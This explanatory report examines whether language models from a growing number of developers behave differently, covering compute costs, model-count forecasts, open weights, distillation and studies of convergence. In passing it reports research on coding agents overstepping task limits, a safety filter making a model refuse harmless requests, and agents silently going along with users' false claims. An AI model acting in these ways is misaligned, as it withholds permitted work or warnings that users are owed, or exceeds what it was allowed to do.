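# Growing diversity of AI model behaviour and its effect on coordination and oversight

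## What it means for AI models to differ in behaviour

A large language model is a computer program that has learned from a large body of text to continue whatever text it receives. Companies and research institutes adapt such models to answer questions, write software and carry out tasks on a computer. Two models differ in behaviour when they do different things in the same situation. For example, one may answer a question that the other declines, or edit a file that the other leaves alone.

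OpenAI, Anthropic and Google in the United States, Alibaba and DeepSeek in China, and Mistral in France all train their own models, as do many smaller organisations. If the number of developers keeps growing, the models in use may come to behave less alike. This matters to people who try to agree on common safety rules, to AI agents that have to work with one another, and to people who test and supervise the models. More varied behaviour is not obviously bad, because a *monoculture*, in which many decisions rest on one model or on models that behave alike, can let a single flaw appear everywhere at once.

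### How a model comes to behave as it does

A *developer* is an organisation that trains a language model, either from scratch or by substantially training someone else's model further. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review by more than 100 independent experts, divides model development into stages and notes that different developers sometimes carry out different stages.

The developer first gathers text and filters it, for example to remove duplicates and harmful material. During *pretraining*, the model processes billions or trillions of examples, and an algorithm adjusts the strengths of its internal connections, known as weights or parameters, when the model makes mistakes. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips and produces a *base model*, which has absorbed a great deal of information but does not yet act as an assistant. The developer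 decides which sources, languages and subjects to include, and in what proportions. Models differ less as a result of these decisions than one might expect, because the large developers draw on overlapping data.

*Post-training* shapes how the base model behaves. In supervised fine-tuning, the developer trains it further on chosen examples. In reinforcement learning, the developer rewards some outputs and penalises others, based on people's preferences or an automatic check, such as whether code runs correctly. Post-training is where the developer's own view of good conduct most directly affects how far the model defers to a user, when it refuses and how much it warns. *Whose Norms?* (2026) compared base models with their post-trained versions and found that the shift differed between model families. Meta's Llama and Alibaba's Qwen, for instance, became more willing to allow a personal preference.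 The finding is only correlational, since developers describe their training aims in general terms and keep most of the data and reward criteria to themselves.

The Allen Institute for AI, a research institute in the United States, is one developer that publishes everything. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes how the institute trained a base model on up to 5.9 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), then on 100 billion more chosen to strengthen mathematics, code and general knowledge, and then on long documents. It made three variants from this base. Think writes out its reasoning before it answers. Instruct gives short, direct replies. The institute made RL-Zero by applying reinforcement learning directly to the base, without first training it on worked examples. For the larger Think model, the base stages took about 47 days and post-training about nine, so most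 of the differences in how the variants respond came from a small part of the training.

The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) defines an agent built on a language model as the model plus a *harness*, the code that composes the model's instructions, calls tools such as a web browser, keeps track of what has happened so far, and runs the cycle of reasoning, acting and observing. The company that builds the harness is often not the one that trained the model. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026), a test of whether coding agents overstep the limits of their task, found that the same models behaved very differently in different harnesses, and traced the variation to the tools and the framework. *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (2026) reviews evidence that changing the harness also changes what the same model can do. Strictly speaking, then, comparing behaviour means comparing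 models in particular harnesses.

### Open weights, fine-tuning and distillation

Some developers let others use a model only through their own servers. Others release an *open-weight* model, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify. Olmo 3 is "fully open", meaning that its developer also released the training data, the code and the intermediate versions. A developer cannot recall an open-weight model after release, and people who download it can remove its safeguards more easily than if they could use it only through the developer's servers.

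Open weights let a hospital or start-up develop a model without pretraining one, by downloading a base model and fine-tuning it on its own material. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) counts a model as derived from another if it inherits the other's weights before further training or adaptation; sharing an architecture or code is not enough. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) traces 146 derivatives, many of them by outside developers, to a single base model from IBM. Not all derivatives are meaningfully new. Of the eighteen made directly from IBM's base, five were fine-tunes and the rest were quantisations, which store the same weights at lower precision to save memory.

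*Distillation* also passes behaviour from one model to another. A developer trains a "student" model on the outputs of a stronger "teacher" so that the student learns to imitate it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites work in which as few as 1,000 examples from a leading model were enough to fine-tune a highly capable one, and adds that the method works even when the teacher's weights are secret. Because the student inherits no weights from the teacher, it is not a derivative under the definition in *Economies of Open Intelligence*, and a family tree of models would show no link between the two even if they behaved alike.

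### Four quantities under one word

Writers on language models use "diversity" for several different things. Dhingra (2026), in *Magic, Madness, Heaven, Sin*, sorts the research on variation in a model's output by what each strand wants from it, and finds the same variation praised as creativity in one and condemned as error in another. For a population of models, four quantities need separate names:

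1. The number of developers.
2. The number of distinct base models, with all derivatives of one base counting as one.
3. *Behavioural spread*: how much models differ in what they do in the same situation.
4. Independence of failures: how little one model's failure on a case reveals about whether another will fail there too. The opposite is *correlated error*, where two models fail on the same cases, or give the same wrong answer, more often than a stated baseline predicts. (The baseline is necessary because two models that are each wrong 30% of the time will both be wrong on 9% of cases by chance alone.)

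The number of developers can rise while the number of base models barely changes, because many firms can fine-tune the same model. Something like this seems to be happening with open-weight models. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) tracked new fine-tunes and adaptations on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing such models, and found that the share made from Alibaba's Qwen family rose from 1% in January 2024 to 69% in February 2026. Qwen includes many models, so the concentration is less extreme than the 69% figure suggests, but a great deal of this work still builds on one developer's pretraining.

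A plain count also ignores how much people use each model. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) cites an estimate that by late 2025 three companies supplied 88% of the business market for access to language models through developers' servers. Biologists meet the same difficulty when a few species make up most of a habitat, and *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse* (2025) borrows one of their remedies, the Hill–Shannon diversity. If *pᵢ* is the share of model *i*, the effective number of models is

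*D* = exp(−Σ *pᵢ* ln *pᵢ*).

Ten models with equal shares of use give *D* = 10. If one of the ten has 91% of the use and the others have 1% each, *D* falls to about 1.6. This form of the formula corrects for unequal use but not for similarity, so two models that behave identically still count as two.

The number of base models does not determine how much behaviour varies. The three Olmo variants share one base model but behave differently. Models from different developers can also give the same answer. Parikh (2026), in *Low-Cost Assays for Measuring Model Behavior Across Vendors and Releases*, asked 44 models from more than a dozen developers to pick a word, and 27 answered "serendipity" at least once in four tries.

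The difference between spread and independence of failures is the easiest to overlook. Suppose two pairs of models answer 100 factual questions and 100 questions of taste, and each model gets 10 of the factual questions wrong. In the first pair, both models give the same wrong answers to the same 10 questions, and they disagree on 20 questions of taste. In the second pair, each model gets a different 10 wrong, and they agree on every question of taste. Both pairs disagree on 20 of the 200 questions, so by this measure their spread is equal. But a user who compared the two models' factual answers would notice all 20 errors in the second pair and none in the first.

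### Two hard cases

Suppose a tenant asks three assistants how much notice a landlord must give. One assistant is brisk, one is warm, and one makes a joke, but all three say thirty days when the right answer is sixty. Asking all three makes the tenant more confident in the wrong answer without giving them any more reason to believe it.

Something similar happens when several characters run on one model. *Behavioral Assurance for Socially Deployed AI Agents* (2026) put the same questions to a set of such characters. When asked whether 0.1 + 0.2 equals 0.3, only the character specified as a physics student added that the answer differs in the approximate arithmetic that computers use. Otherwise, the shared model seems to have supplied the core of the advice while the persona changed the details around it, so two agents could feel distinct to talk to but recommend much the same thing. The paper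 used one testbed and studied advice in general, not mistakes in particular. But if the core of the advice is wrong, one would expect every character to get it wrong, so the tenant would hear different tones without getting an independent check on the advice.

Three coding agents with equal scores on a standard programming test can still behave differently. Suppose a project's documentation requires Greenwich time for every stored date, but a user insists that the project uses local time and asks for a change based on that belief. All three agents write working code, but only one mentions that the instruction contradicts the documentation. The test scores don't reflect this difference because they measure whether the code works, not what the agent tells the user.

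Parikh found this difference in real coding agents, some of which never went along silently with a claim of this kind while others always did. He did not match the agents on ability, so the equal scores here are an assumption, made to show that equally skilled agents can differ in candour. Agents can also reach the same end result through different decisions, so *Who Is Behind the Harness?* (2026) records which files an agent inspects, which checks it chooses, when it retries and in what order it edits. In one of its situations, the user's specification conflicts with an outdated test in the project.

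A claim that AI models are becoming more diverse means little unless it specifies the situation and the kind of difference. For example, comparing models' tone won't reveal whether they make the same mistakes, and comparing their test scores won't reveal whether they tell users about problems.

### Functional and response diversity

Ecologists use *functional diversity* to mean variety in the jobs that parts of a system do, and *response diversity* to mean variety in how parts that do the same job react to a shock. In an orchard, bees pollinate the trees and earthworms loosen the soil, which is functional diversity. If honeybees stay in the hive through a cold spring but bumblebees still fly, the trees bear fruit. Only response diversity gives this protection, since earthworms can't pollinate the trees. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* likens response diversity to insurance, because when one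 species declines, others that respond differently to the same conditions make up for it.

In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) apply the distinction to systems of several models. A team in which one model writes code, another searches the web and a third reviews the result has functional diversity, and can do more than any one of them alone. But if the reviewer fails, neither of the others takes its place. Whether adding two more reviewers creates redundancy in practice depends on how the three react to the same trouble, such as a misleading document or an oddly worded request. If they share a blind spot, the extra reviewers add no protection against it.

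Tieman and Markou conclude that one should define diversity relative to the property it is meant to protect. They warn that models may not behave independently even if they differ in provider, architecture, size and training procedure. For agents, they would compare the complete configuration, including instructions, memory, tools and harness. They also propose a way to estimate the relevant kind of difference from models' outputs alone. Across 38 models, greater difference on this estimate was associated with fewer shared errors.

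By this standard, the tenant's assistants have no response diversity on the question that matters. The coding agents have some when the shock is a mistaken instruction, but it is less useful than it sounds. A user who picks one of the three at random has a two-in-three chance of getting no warning. The warning reaches the user reliably only if all three agents work on the task, or if someone knows in advance which one to choose. If someone does know, it would be better for all three to give the warning, which would reduce diversity. Varied responses are useful mainly where nobody can tell beforehand which one will turn out to be right.

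### Three claims

The argument that growing diversity matters for AI safety rests on three claims.

The first claim is that the number of organisations training language models rises by default, without anyone adopting a policy to increase it. This might be true at the frontier, among the developers of the most capable models at a given date, or only below it, among those who adapt other people's models.

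The second claim is that model behaviour becomes more varied as the number of developers grows. This could be false even if the first claim is true, for instance because new developers fine-tune the same few base models, distil the same few teacher models, or post-train towards the same idea of a good assistant.

According to the third, spread changes what people and machines can do together. It may make it harder for developers to agree on *norms*, rules that each follows partly because it expects the others to. Agents that run on different models may find it harder to develop shared *conventions*, and overseers may have more kinds of system to test and monitor. Spread may also alter *resilience*, the ability of the systems as a whole to keep working, or at least avoid serious harm, when some of them fail. Resilience depends less on the number of developers than on how independently their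 models fail.

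## Why more organisations may come to train large language models

The case for expecting the number of developers to rise by default rests on three premises:

1. It gets cheaper to train a model to a given level of ability.
2. Organisations go on benefiting from having a model of their own.
3. Nothing keeps new organisations out, whether a shortage of chips, a rival's head start or a law.

Together these premises imply that each time costs fall, more organisations can afford to train a useful model, and some of them will. The evidence for falling costs is good. The other two premises are more open to dispute, and how well they hold depends on whether the models are at the frontier or some way behind it.

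### How training gets cheaper

Researchers usually track the cost of training through *compute*, the amount of computation it takes. They count it in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, describe how money turns into performance in two steps. A developer that invests *i* dollars gets *b* = *f*ₕ(*i*) operations from its chips, and its algorithms turn these operations into a model with performance

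*p* = *f*ₐ(*b*) = *f*ₐ(*f*ₕ(*i*)).

Performance here means something directly measurable, such as how well the model predicts the next word. Both functions improve with time. AI chips have roughly doubled in operations per dollar every two years, a 1.4-fold gain each year. In image recognition, better algorithms halved the compute needed for a given accuracy every nine months, a 2.5-fold reduction each year. Multiplied together, these gains cut the cost of a fixed level of performance by a factor of about 3.6 each year.

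Actual prices have fallen at about that speed. Pilz and colleagues report that training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021, a fall by a factor of 3.8 a year. They have less evidence for language models. Training OpenAI's GPT-3 took at least $4.6 million of rented compute in 2020. Two years later, the company Mosaic claimed that it could match GPT-3's performance for a tenth of the price, which would be a fall by a factor of 3.2 a year.

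Suppose a training run costs $100 million today. If the cost of the same performance falls by a factor of three each year, an equally good model will cost $100 million ÷ 3³, or about $3.7 million, after three years. If it falls by a factor of six each year, the model will cost $100 million ÷ 6³, or about $460,000. A large university might be able to pay $3.7 million, and many small firms could pay $460,000.

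Nobody knows the true rate well enough to choose between these. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025), a projection by a nonprofit institute that tracks AI development, cites estimates of algorithmic progress ranging from 1.8-fold to 5.3-fold a year. Estimates of hardware improvement are closer together, at 1.3-fold to 1.4-fold. Multiplying the two low estimates gives a combined rate of 2.3-fold a year and a cost of $7.8 million after three years. With the high estimates, the rate is 7.4-fold and the cost falls to $0.24 million, less than a thirtieth as much.

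These sums also cover only the final training run, and a developer must first work out what to run. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) notes that most of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went on research and experiments. A later entrant can skip many of those experiments if someone has published the results, but it still needs engineers who can keep a large cluster of chips working on one job. The full cost of entry is therefore higher than the example suggests, though it is probably falling too.

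### More developers reach a fixed level, and the richest go further

Cheaper training lets more organisations afford a given level of performance, which Pilz and colleagues call the *access effect*. It also gives every organisation, including those with the largest budgets, more performance for the same money, which they call the *performance effect*. They adapted both concepts from *Social and Governance Implications of Improved Data Efficiency*, in which Tucker and colleagues (2020) applied the same reasoning to the amount of data that training requires.

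Suppose a university can spend $3.7 million on a training run every year, a large company can spend $100 million, and training efficiency improves threefold a year for both. After three years, the university can train a model as capable as the company's first. By then, the company's $100 million buys a model that would have cost $2.7 billion at the start, so the university always stays three years behind.

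That assumes the company's budget stays fixed, but leading developers' budgets have grown. Pilz and colleagues put the cost of training at about $4.6 million for GPT-3 in 2020 and a reported $100 million at most for GPT-4 in 2023, which is close to a tripling every year. Epoch AI also estimates that hardware spending for the largest run has grown about threefold a year. If the company in the example triples its budget annually, the university matches the company's year-zero model in year three, its year-one model in year five and its year-two model in year seven. The university's lag therefore grows from three years to five, even though its own models improve every year.

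So the same fall in cost can let many organisations train a model as good as GPT-4 while only a few can train the most advanced models. Pilz and colleagues expect large investors to find new capabilities first for this reason, and smaller companies to specialise where the leaders compete less. Their examples from 2023 include models for finance, coding assistance and role-play that outperformed GPT-4 in their niches, despite being much less capable in general. They also expect individuals and research groups to try a wider range of uses than companies do, once costs fall far enough.

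The gap between leading and smaller developers can close as performance nears a ceiling, because the performance effect fades while the access effect continues. Programs that read handwritten digits passed 99% accuracy in the early 2000s, and bigger budgets have improved them very little since. A language model used only to filter out harmful phrases may reach a similar ceiling. Even then, a leading developer may keep its customers by building its model into products they already use, as Google did when it connected its chatbot to its search engine and office software. The leading developers of general-purpose models are raising their spending quickly, which suggests that they don't expect to reach a ceiling soon.

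### Two forecasts of how many models there will be

Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, estimated how many models released by the end of 2028 will exceed various training compute thresholds. One threshold is 10²⁵ FLOP, above which European law imposes extra duties on developers. They used Epoch AI's database of "notable" models, which includes models that are, for example, highly cited, widely used, expensive to train or the best at some task when released.

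They start with all the compute available for AI, which they expect to grow about 4.1-fold a year. They assign 40% of it to training released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30% in 2027 and 2028. They then divide the training compute among models of different sizes in the same pattern as in 2017–2023. In 2023, models within a factor of ten of the largest used about 90% of it. They draw models at random from each size band until that band's compute runs out, and repeat the process 1,000 times with different assumptions about growth and about how much compute the largest training run uses.

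The median forecast is that 165 models will have been trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP by the end of 2028, up from 23 at the end of 2024, with a 90% interval of 103 to 306. The forecast adds 22 models in 2025, then 32, 40 and 48 in the following years, so the total grows faster than linearly. Its percentage growth falls each year, so it grows more slowly than an exponential.

Epoch AI took a different route to the same kind of forecast a month later. It projected the size of the largest run from spending, chip prices and training time, extrapolated the number of notable models released each year, and spread those models below the largest run in the historical pattern. It counts each base model once, however many post-trained versions its developer releases. At 10²⁶ FLOP the two forecasts compare as follows:

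| Models above 10²⁶ FLOP by the end of | Kumar and Manning, median (90% interval) | Epoch AI, median |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 7 (3–11) | 10 |
| 2026 | 24 (12–38) | about 30 |
| 2027 | 47 (27–81) | 80 |
| 2028 | 81 (45–148) | – |
| 2029 | – | 235 |

The two forecasts agree closely for the first two years, but by the end of 2027 Epoch AI's median is at the very top of Kumar and Manning's interval. Both forecasts extrapolate from the same database, so their early agreement is weaker evidence of accuracy than agreement between forecasts based on separate data would be. Both groups also tested their methods on past years. All of Kumar and Manning's 90% intervals for 2020–2023 contained the true counts, but they had fitted their model to data that included those years. Epoch AI ran a harder test, using only data up to 2022 to predict the number of new models in 2024, and missed by an average of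 five models across four thresholds.

Later counts fit the forecasts so far. Epoch AI had identified 33 models above 10²⁵ FLOP by about mid-2025, roughly halfway between Kumar and Manning's medians for the end of 2024 and the end of 2025. In April 2026, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) said that tens more were likely to pass this level within months. Exact counts are getting harder to make. The *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual survey by Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI (Stanford HAI, 2026), notes that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose the size of several of their largest models or of the data used to train them.

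Near the frontier, by contrast, Kumar and Manning forecast a roughly steady number of new models each year. They counted models trained with at least about a third, a tenth or a thirtieth of the compute of the largest model to date (0.5, 1 and 1.5 orders of magnitude below it). The median forecasts for 2025 to 2028 stay near 7, 15 and 21–22 models a year. The intervals are wide, at 7 to 35 models for the one-tenth cut-off in 2028.

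This stability largely follows from the method. Kumar and Manning measure each model against the largest of its year and assume that the distribution of compute over these relative sizes keeps its shape. Under that assumption, more total compute makes the largest model bigger but doesn't increase the number of models close to it in size. The historical record doesn't contradict the assumption. The number of models with a tenth or more of the leader's compute was 7 in 2020, 19 in 2021, 16 in 2022 and 11 in 2023. Epoch AI finds a slight upward trend over a longer period, which it calls weak, and extrapolates it to 11 such models in 2030. Its alternative scenarios give 3 and 56 models.

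Both forecasts count models rather than developers, and one developer can release several models in a year, so the totals could rise with no new developers. Kumar and Manning assumed that more organisations would train at the largest scale, citing the arrival of xAI, Inflection and Mistral. They therefore gave more weight to cases in which the largest training run takes a small share of the year's compute. If it takes half, at most two developers can train a model that big, and if it takes 5%, up to twenty can. Their forecast already depends on the assumption that the number of developers will rise, so using the forecast as evidence for that rise would be circular.

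### Reasons to train a model when one could rent it

An organisation that can afford to train a model may not want to, because it can pay to use someone else's, and that is getting cheaper too. Epoch AI estimates that the cost of running a language model at a fixed level of performance has fallen between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the level. Even a 9-fold annual fall is faster than the highest combined rate given above for training costs. A hospital that wants help with discharge letters and has no other requirements will find renting more attractive every year, even as training gets cheaper.

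Open-weight models further weaken the case for training from scratch. In October 2026 Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* listed GLM-5.3, from the Chinese developer Z.ai, as the best open-weight model on its index of cybersecurity ability, at the level the best closed models had reached six to seven months earlier. The lag may be longer or shorter in areas other than cybersecurity. But if it is similar in general, all but the best-funded organisations would spend a year training a model and end up with something worse than they could download for free. Most would do better to take an open-weight model and train it further. This makes them developers if the further training is substantial, but it adds no new base model.

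The lag is also much shorter than the years between the university and the company in the example, partly because Z.ai has far more money than a university department. The example also leaves out imitation. Developers just behind the leaders can learn from published methods and from staff who change employers, and they can distil the leaders' models.

The remaining reasons concern control. A company that builds its products on a rented model depends on a supplier that can raise the price, change the model or withdraw it. Downloading an open-weight model protects the company against all of these for the version it has, but does not guarantee access to the next one. A government may worry about this dependence more than a company does, since the supplier usually answers to a foreign government. Language is another reason, because the leading developers have little commercial incentive to work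 hard on a language with few speakers. A national institute might choose a different mixture of training text.

Several entrants fit this description, though their motives are not always on record. Epoch AI's list of developers with a model above 10²⁵ FLOP includes Aramco, Saudi Arabia's state oil company, as well as Mistral in France and Huawei in China. Stanford HAI credits South Korea with five notable models in 2025, most of them from LG AI Research, and France, Canada and the United Kingdom with one each. National models therefore exist, but few from outside the United States and China were prominent enough to be counted as notable.

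China is the clearest case of large-scale entry. *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (August 2026), by AIAL, an AI accountability research group in Dublin, named Moonshot, DeepSeek, Alibaba, Baidu, Tencent, Xiaomi and Huawei, besides MiniMax, as Chinese developers with recent releases. The best Chinese models are close to the American frontier on some measures. Stanford HAI's *Inside the AI Index* (2026) reports that Anthropic's top model led the best Chinese one by 2.7% in March 2026. According to a summary by Fudan University, the comparison was between Claude Opus 4.6 and Dola-Seed-2.0 Preview on Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two answers. These votes measure preference, so the gap may differ on long and difficult tasks.

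The Chinese developers have done this on much less private money. Quartz, reporting the Stanford figures, puts private AI investment at $285.9 billion in the United States and $12.4 billion in China, and adds that government funds have put an estimated $184 billion into Chinese AI firms since 2000. The Chinese developers also don't earn much yet: Epoch AI puts the AI revenue of China's six leading firms at about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic earn between them. Some of that revenue comes indirectly, from cloud services and advertising, so a model can be worth training for a large internet company that hardly charges for it, though a firm with no other business for the model to support has a harder time.

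Universities and other public institutions play a small part. Stanford HAI attributes 87 of the notable models of 2025 to industry, five to collaborations between industry and universities, and one to a university alone. The access effect can still let an organisation with a modest budget compete on some benchmarks. Stanford HAI also reports that a later version of the Allen Institute's Olmo did about as well as xAI's Grok 4 on several benchmarks with nearly 90 times fewer parameters, and credits this to careful selection of the training data.

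### What could keep the number small

The most obvious obstacle to competing with the leading developers is how much they spend. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent $433 million on compute and infrastructure in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, a rate of tens of billions a year. OpenAI has committed about $50 billion to compute for 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget by Epoch AI's estimate.

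Epoch AI measures the compute that developers use in equivalents of the Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip. It estimates that at the end of 2025 OpenAI used about 1.7 million, Google DeepMind 1.6 million, Anthropic 1.2 million, Meta's laboratory 1.0 million, and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) 0.6 million. The uncertainty ranges for OpenAI and Google DeepMind overlap so much that either could have been ahead. No one company dominates this group, which is some evidence against a winner-take-all market. But the estimates cover only American developers, so they don't show how far behind Chinese developers are.

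A few companies also own most of the chips. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together held about 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% at the start of 2024, according to Epoch AI. OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of the compute they use from companies like these, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users* (2026). Renting lets new developers train a model without building a data centre, but it leaves them dependent on suppliers that in several cases train competing models and can decide whom to serve in a shortage. There is even less choice in chip manufacturing, since the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost every leading AI chip.

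The leaders may also get more from each chip. The example assumed that the university and the company benefit equally from every improvement in efficiency, which Pilz and colleagues doubt. OpenAI published the architecture, data and algorithms behind GPT-2 in 2019 but almost none of this for GPT-4 in 2023. Google, Meta and Amazon design their own chips, which their staff can probably use earlier and more cheaply than outsiders can. The Chinese developers are only a short time behind, which suggests that secrets leak or that others rediscover them fairly quickly. Secrecy is therefore probably a smaller obstacle than the cost of compute.

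Developers also leave. Microsoft hired most of Inflection's staff in March 2024, a year before Kumar and Manning cited Inflection as a newcomer at the frontier. xAI's merger into the rocket company SpaceX did not change the number of developers, though SpaceX now rents some of its data-centre capacity to Anthropic and Google.

A fall in investment would probably first reduce the number of developers at the frontier. In the conservative scenario of Epoch AI's projection, disappointing progress limits the cost of hardware for the largest training run to about $30 billion in 2030, compared with $200 billion in the median scenario. Only one or two developers keep spending at that level, and about three models a year come out near the frontier. Even so, there are 61 models above 10²⁶ FLOP by 2030. The scenario assumes a plateau rather than a collapse, which could be worse for smaller developers,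 many of which depend on investors' money. But a collapse might also leave many chips available to rent at low prices, so its effect on the number of new developers is hard to predict.

By contrast, restrictions on open weights would hurt developers who build on released models, not frontier developers. Pilz and colleagues point out that releasing a model's parameters lets others avoid the cost of compute altogether. They also expect that governments may have to restrict the spread of particularly dangerous capabilities. Most new fine-tunes on Hugging Face are based on Qwen models, so if Alibaba or the Chinese government decided to stop their release, a large share of these developers could be left with an ageing base model. Some would stop developing models. A few governments or large firms might pretrain their own base models, and in that case the number of developers would fall while the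 number of base models rose.

### A fixed level and a moving frontier

The number of developers that have trained a model above a given compute threshold has clearly risen. OpenAI's GPT-4, in March 2023, was the first model to pass 10²⁵ FLOP. Epoch AI's list of models above that threshold, from about mid-2025, has 33 models from twelve developers: OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI, Nvidia, Inflection, Mistral, ByteDance, Huawei, Aramco and the company now called Z.ai. Many of the compute estimates are rough, and Epoch AI inferred some of them from benchmark scores. But even without Inflection, the number of developers rose from one to eleven in little over two years, which is too large a rise for such errors to explain.

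The list probably understates how many organisations could match GPT-4, because better algorithms achieve the same ability with less compute. DeepSeek isn't on the list, but Stanford HAI reports that its R1 model briefly matched the best American model in February 2025.

Far fewer developers on the same list are at the frontier of compute. The largest training run is xAI's Grok-3, at 4.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Of the other models with a numerical estimate, only five used at least a tenth as much compute: two from Anthropic, one from OpenAI, one from Google and one that Meta was still training. These six models come from five developers, the same five whose chip use Epoch AI now tracks. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic trained 19 of the 33 models.

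There is also little sign that this group is growing. Stanford HAI describes the frontier as increasingly concentrated, and counts 119 notable models in 2023, 98 in 2024 and 95 in 2025. The decline may partly reflect delay, since a model can take years to collect the citations that make it notable. The frontier is somewhat wider when measured by ability instead of compute, because several Chinese developers are only months behind the leaders. But they too got there by spending heavily, and the argument from falling costs does not imply that others will follow them.

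"By default" is therefore a fair description of what happens at a fixed level of ability, but not at the frontier. Even at a fixed level it needs some qualification, because part of the recent entry resulted from government policy. The Chinese state has funded AI firms for years, and Aramco is state-owned. Some of these developers might not exist, or might not last, without government support. That support matters less as costs fall. A model that costs $100 million to train may need it, but many firms could train a $0.46 million model on their own.

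## Whether models from different organisations behave more and more differently

Falling costs let more organisations train a model of a given ability, but they don't make those models behave differently. A new developer could use the same web pages and methods as other developers and produce a model that users can barely tell apart from existing ones. It could also train a model for a purpose or audience that no other developer has in mind.

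To show that models from different developers are diverging in behaviour, researchers need to make the same measurement on older and newer models, because models can differ without growing further apart. Most of the evidence compares models at only one point in time, and the few measurements that cover several years point mostly towards convergence.

### What pushes models apart

Several developers write down how their models should behave, then use the document to create training examples and rewards, and sometimes a separate filter. Anthropic gave Claude 4 Opus a filter built from written rules about dangerous content, especially biological weapons. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) found that this filter led Opus to refuse some harmless requests, such as one for a synthetic biology study plan. They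 attribute most of the differences between Opus and Claude 4 Sonnet on biological topics to the filter, so written rules can make even two models from the same developer behave differently.

Developers also choose different post-training examples and rewards. For instance, post-training made Llama and Qwen more willing to allow a personal preference, while other model families changed in other ways.

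A developer with a small budget may look for customers general assistants serve badly. One result is ClimateGPT, a model fine-tuned to answer climate questions. *Narrowing the Horizon* (Peter, Simperl and Devlin, 2026) compared the climate solutions that different models propose and concluded that specialised models can help preserve a broader range of perspectives.

National law can have a similar effect. China's rules for generative AI, in force since August 2023, require services offered to the public to uphold "core socialist values". A developer that serves the Chinese public therefore has to train its model or filter its answers on political subjects in ways that an American developer need not. The effect may not reach far beyond the subjects the rules cover. In *The One-Word Census*, Parikh (2026) asked models to name a tree, a tool and so on, and found that models from Chinese developers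 gave answers about as conventional as those from the leading American ones.

The same model can behave differently in different harnesses. When Parikh tested how coding agents respond to a user's false claim about a project, Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash went along with the claim without comment in three of six replies in Google's own harness and in all six in another harness, OpenCode. With so few replies, this could be chance, since a difference at least that large would occur nearly one time in five even if the harness had no effect. Other evidence suggests that the setting does matter. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* found large differences between harnesses, and *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) reports that models rank countries differently when the deployment context changes.

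### What pulls them together

Large developers train on overlapping web text, and their base models pick up some of the same preferences from it. Fortier, Chen and West (2026), in *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, tested the base models of Meta's Llama 3.1, the Allen Institute's Olmo 3 and Alibaba's Qwen3. They gave each model the opening of a helpful reply ("Sure! Happy to help.") and the start of a metaphor, and let it continue. All three most often called doubt a shadow and language a bridge. Olmo called time a thief in 85% of its continuations and Qwen did so in 76%, while Llama called it a river in 87%. These models had not yet been post-trained as assistants, so the preferences came from pretraining. Some may have come from text written by other models, which is now common on the web.

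Developers also use similar methods. Most start post-training with supervised fine-tuning. Parikh followed three openly documented post-training pipelines stage by stage and found that supervised fine-tuning moved the models furthest towards the answers other models give, while later stages changed little.

Distillation copies behaviour more directly, and a developer can do something similar by accident if its training data includes another model's writing. When Jiang, Chai and colleagues asked for a description of a range of iPhone cases in *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), DeepSeek-V3 and OpenAI's GPT-4o both wrote "Elevate your iPhone with our" and "with bold, eye-catching". Jiang and colleagues suggest shared data or contamination by model-written text as possible explanations for such overlaps, but they could not confirm either because developers keep the details of their training private.

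Common benchmarks may have a similar effect, since developers who compete on the same test have a reason to train for the same qualities. One such test, RewardBench, ranks *reward models*, the programs that score a model's answers during reinforcement learning. Jiang and colleagues compared the scores of six top-ranked reward models with ratings from 25 people for each answer. The scores matched human ratings less well among answers that people considered about equally good. A reward model may therefore score one answer much higher than others that people like equally, and a developer who trains with it will teach its model to give that answer. If the top-ranked reward models give high scores to the same answers, developers who choose among them will push their models in the same direction.

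### How similar the answers are

Jiang and colleagues conducted the best-known study of similarity between models. They collected 26,070 open-ended requests that people had sent to a chatbot, such as requests for a slogan or a story. They tested more than 70 models on 100 of these requests and reported results for 25 models in detail, with 50 responses from each model to each request. To compare responses, they used a program that turns a text into a list of numbers, called an *embedding*, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The *cosine similarity* of two embeddings is near 1 when the texts have nearly the same meaning and near 0 when they are unrelated.

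Models tended to repeat themselves. In 79% of cases, the average similarity among one model's 50 responses to a request was above 0.8. Responses from two different models were nearly as similar, averaging between 0.71 and 0.82 depending on the pair. Jiang and colleagues also picked out the 50 most similar responses to each request. These came from about eight models on average, whereas all 50 would have come from one model if each model wrote in its own way.

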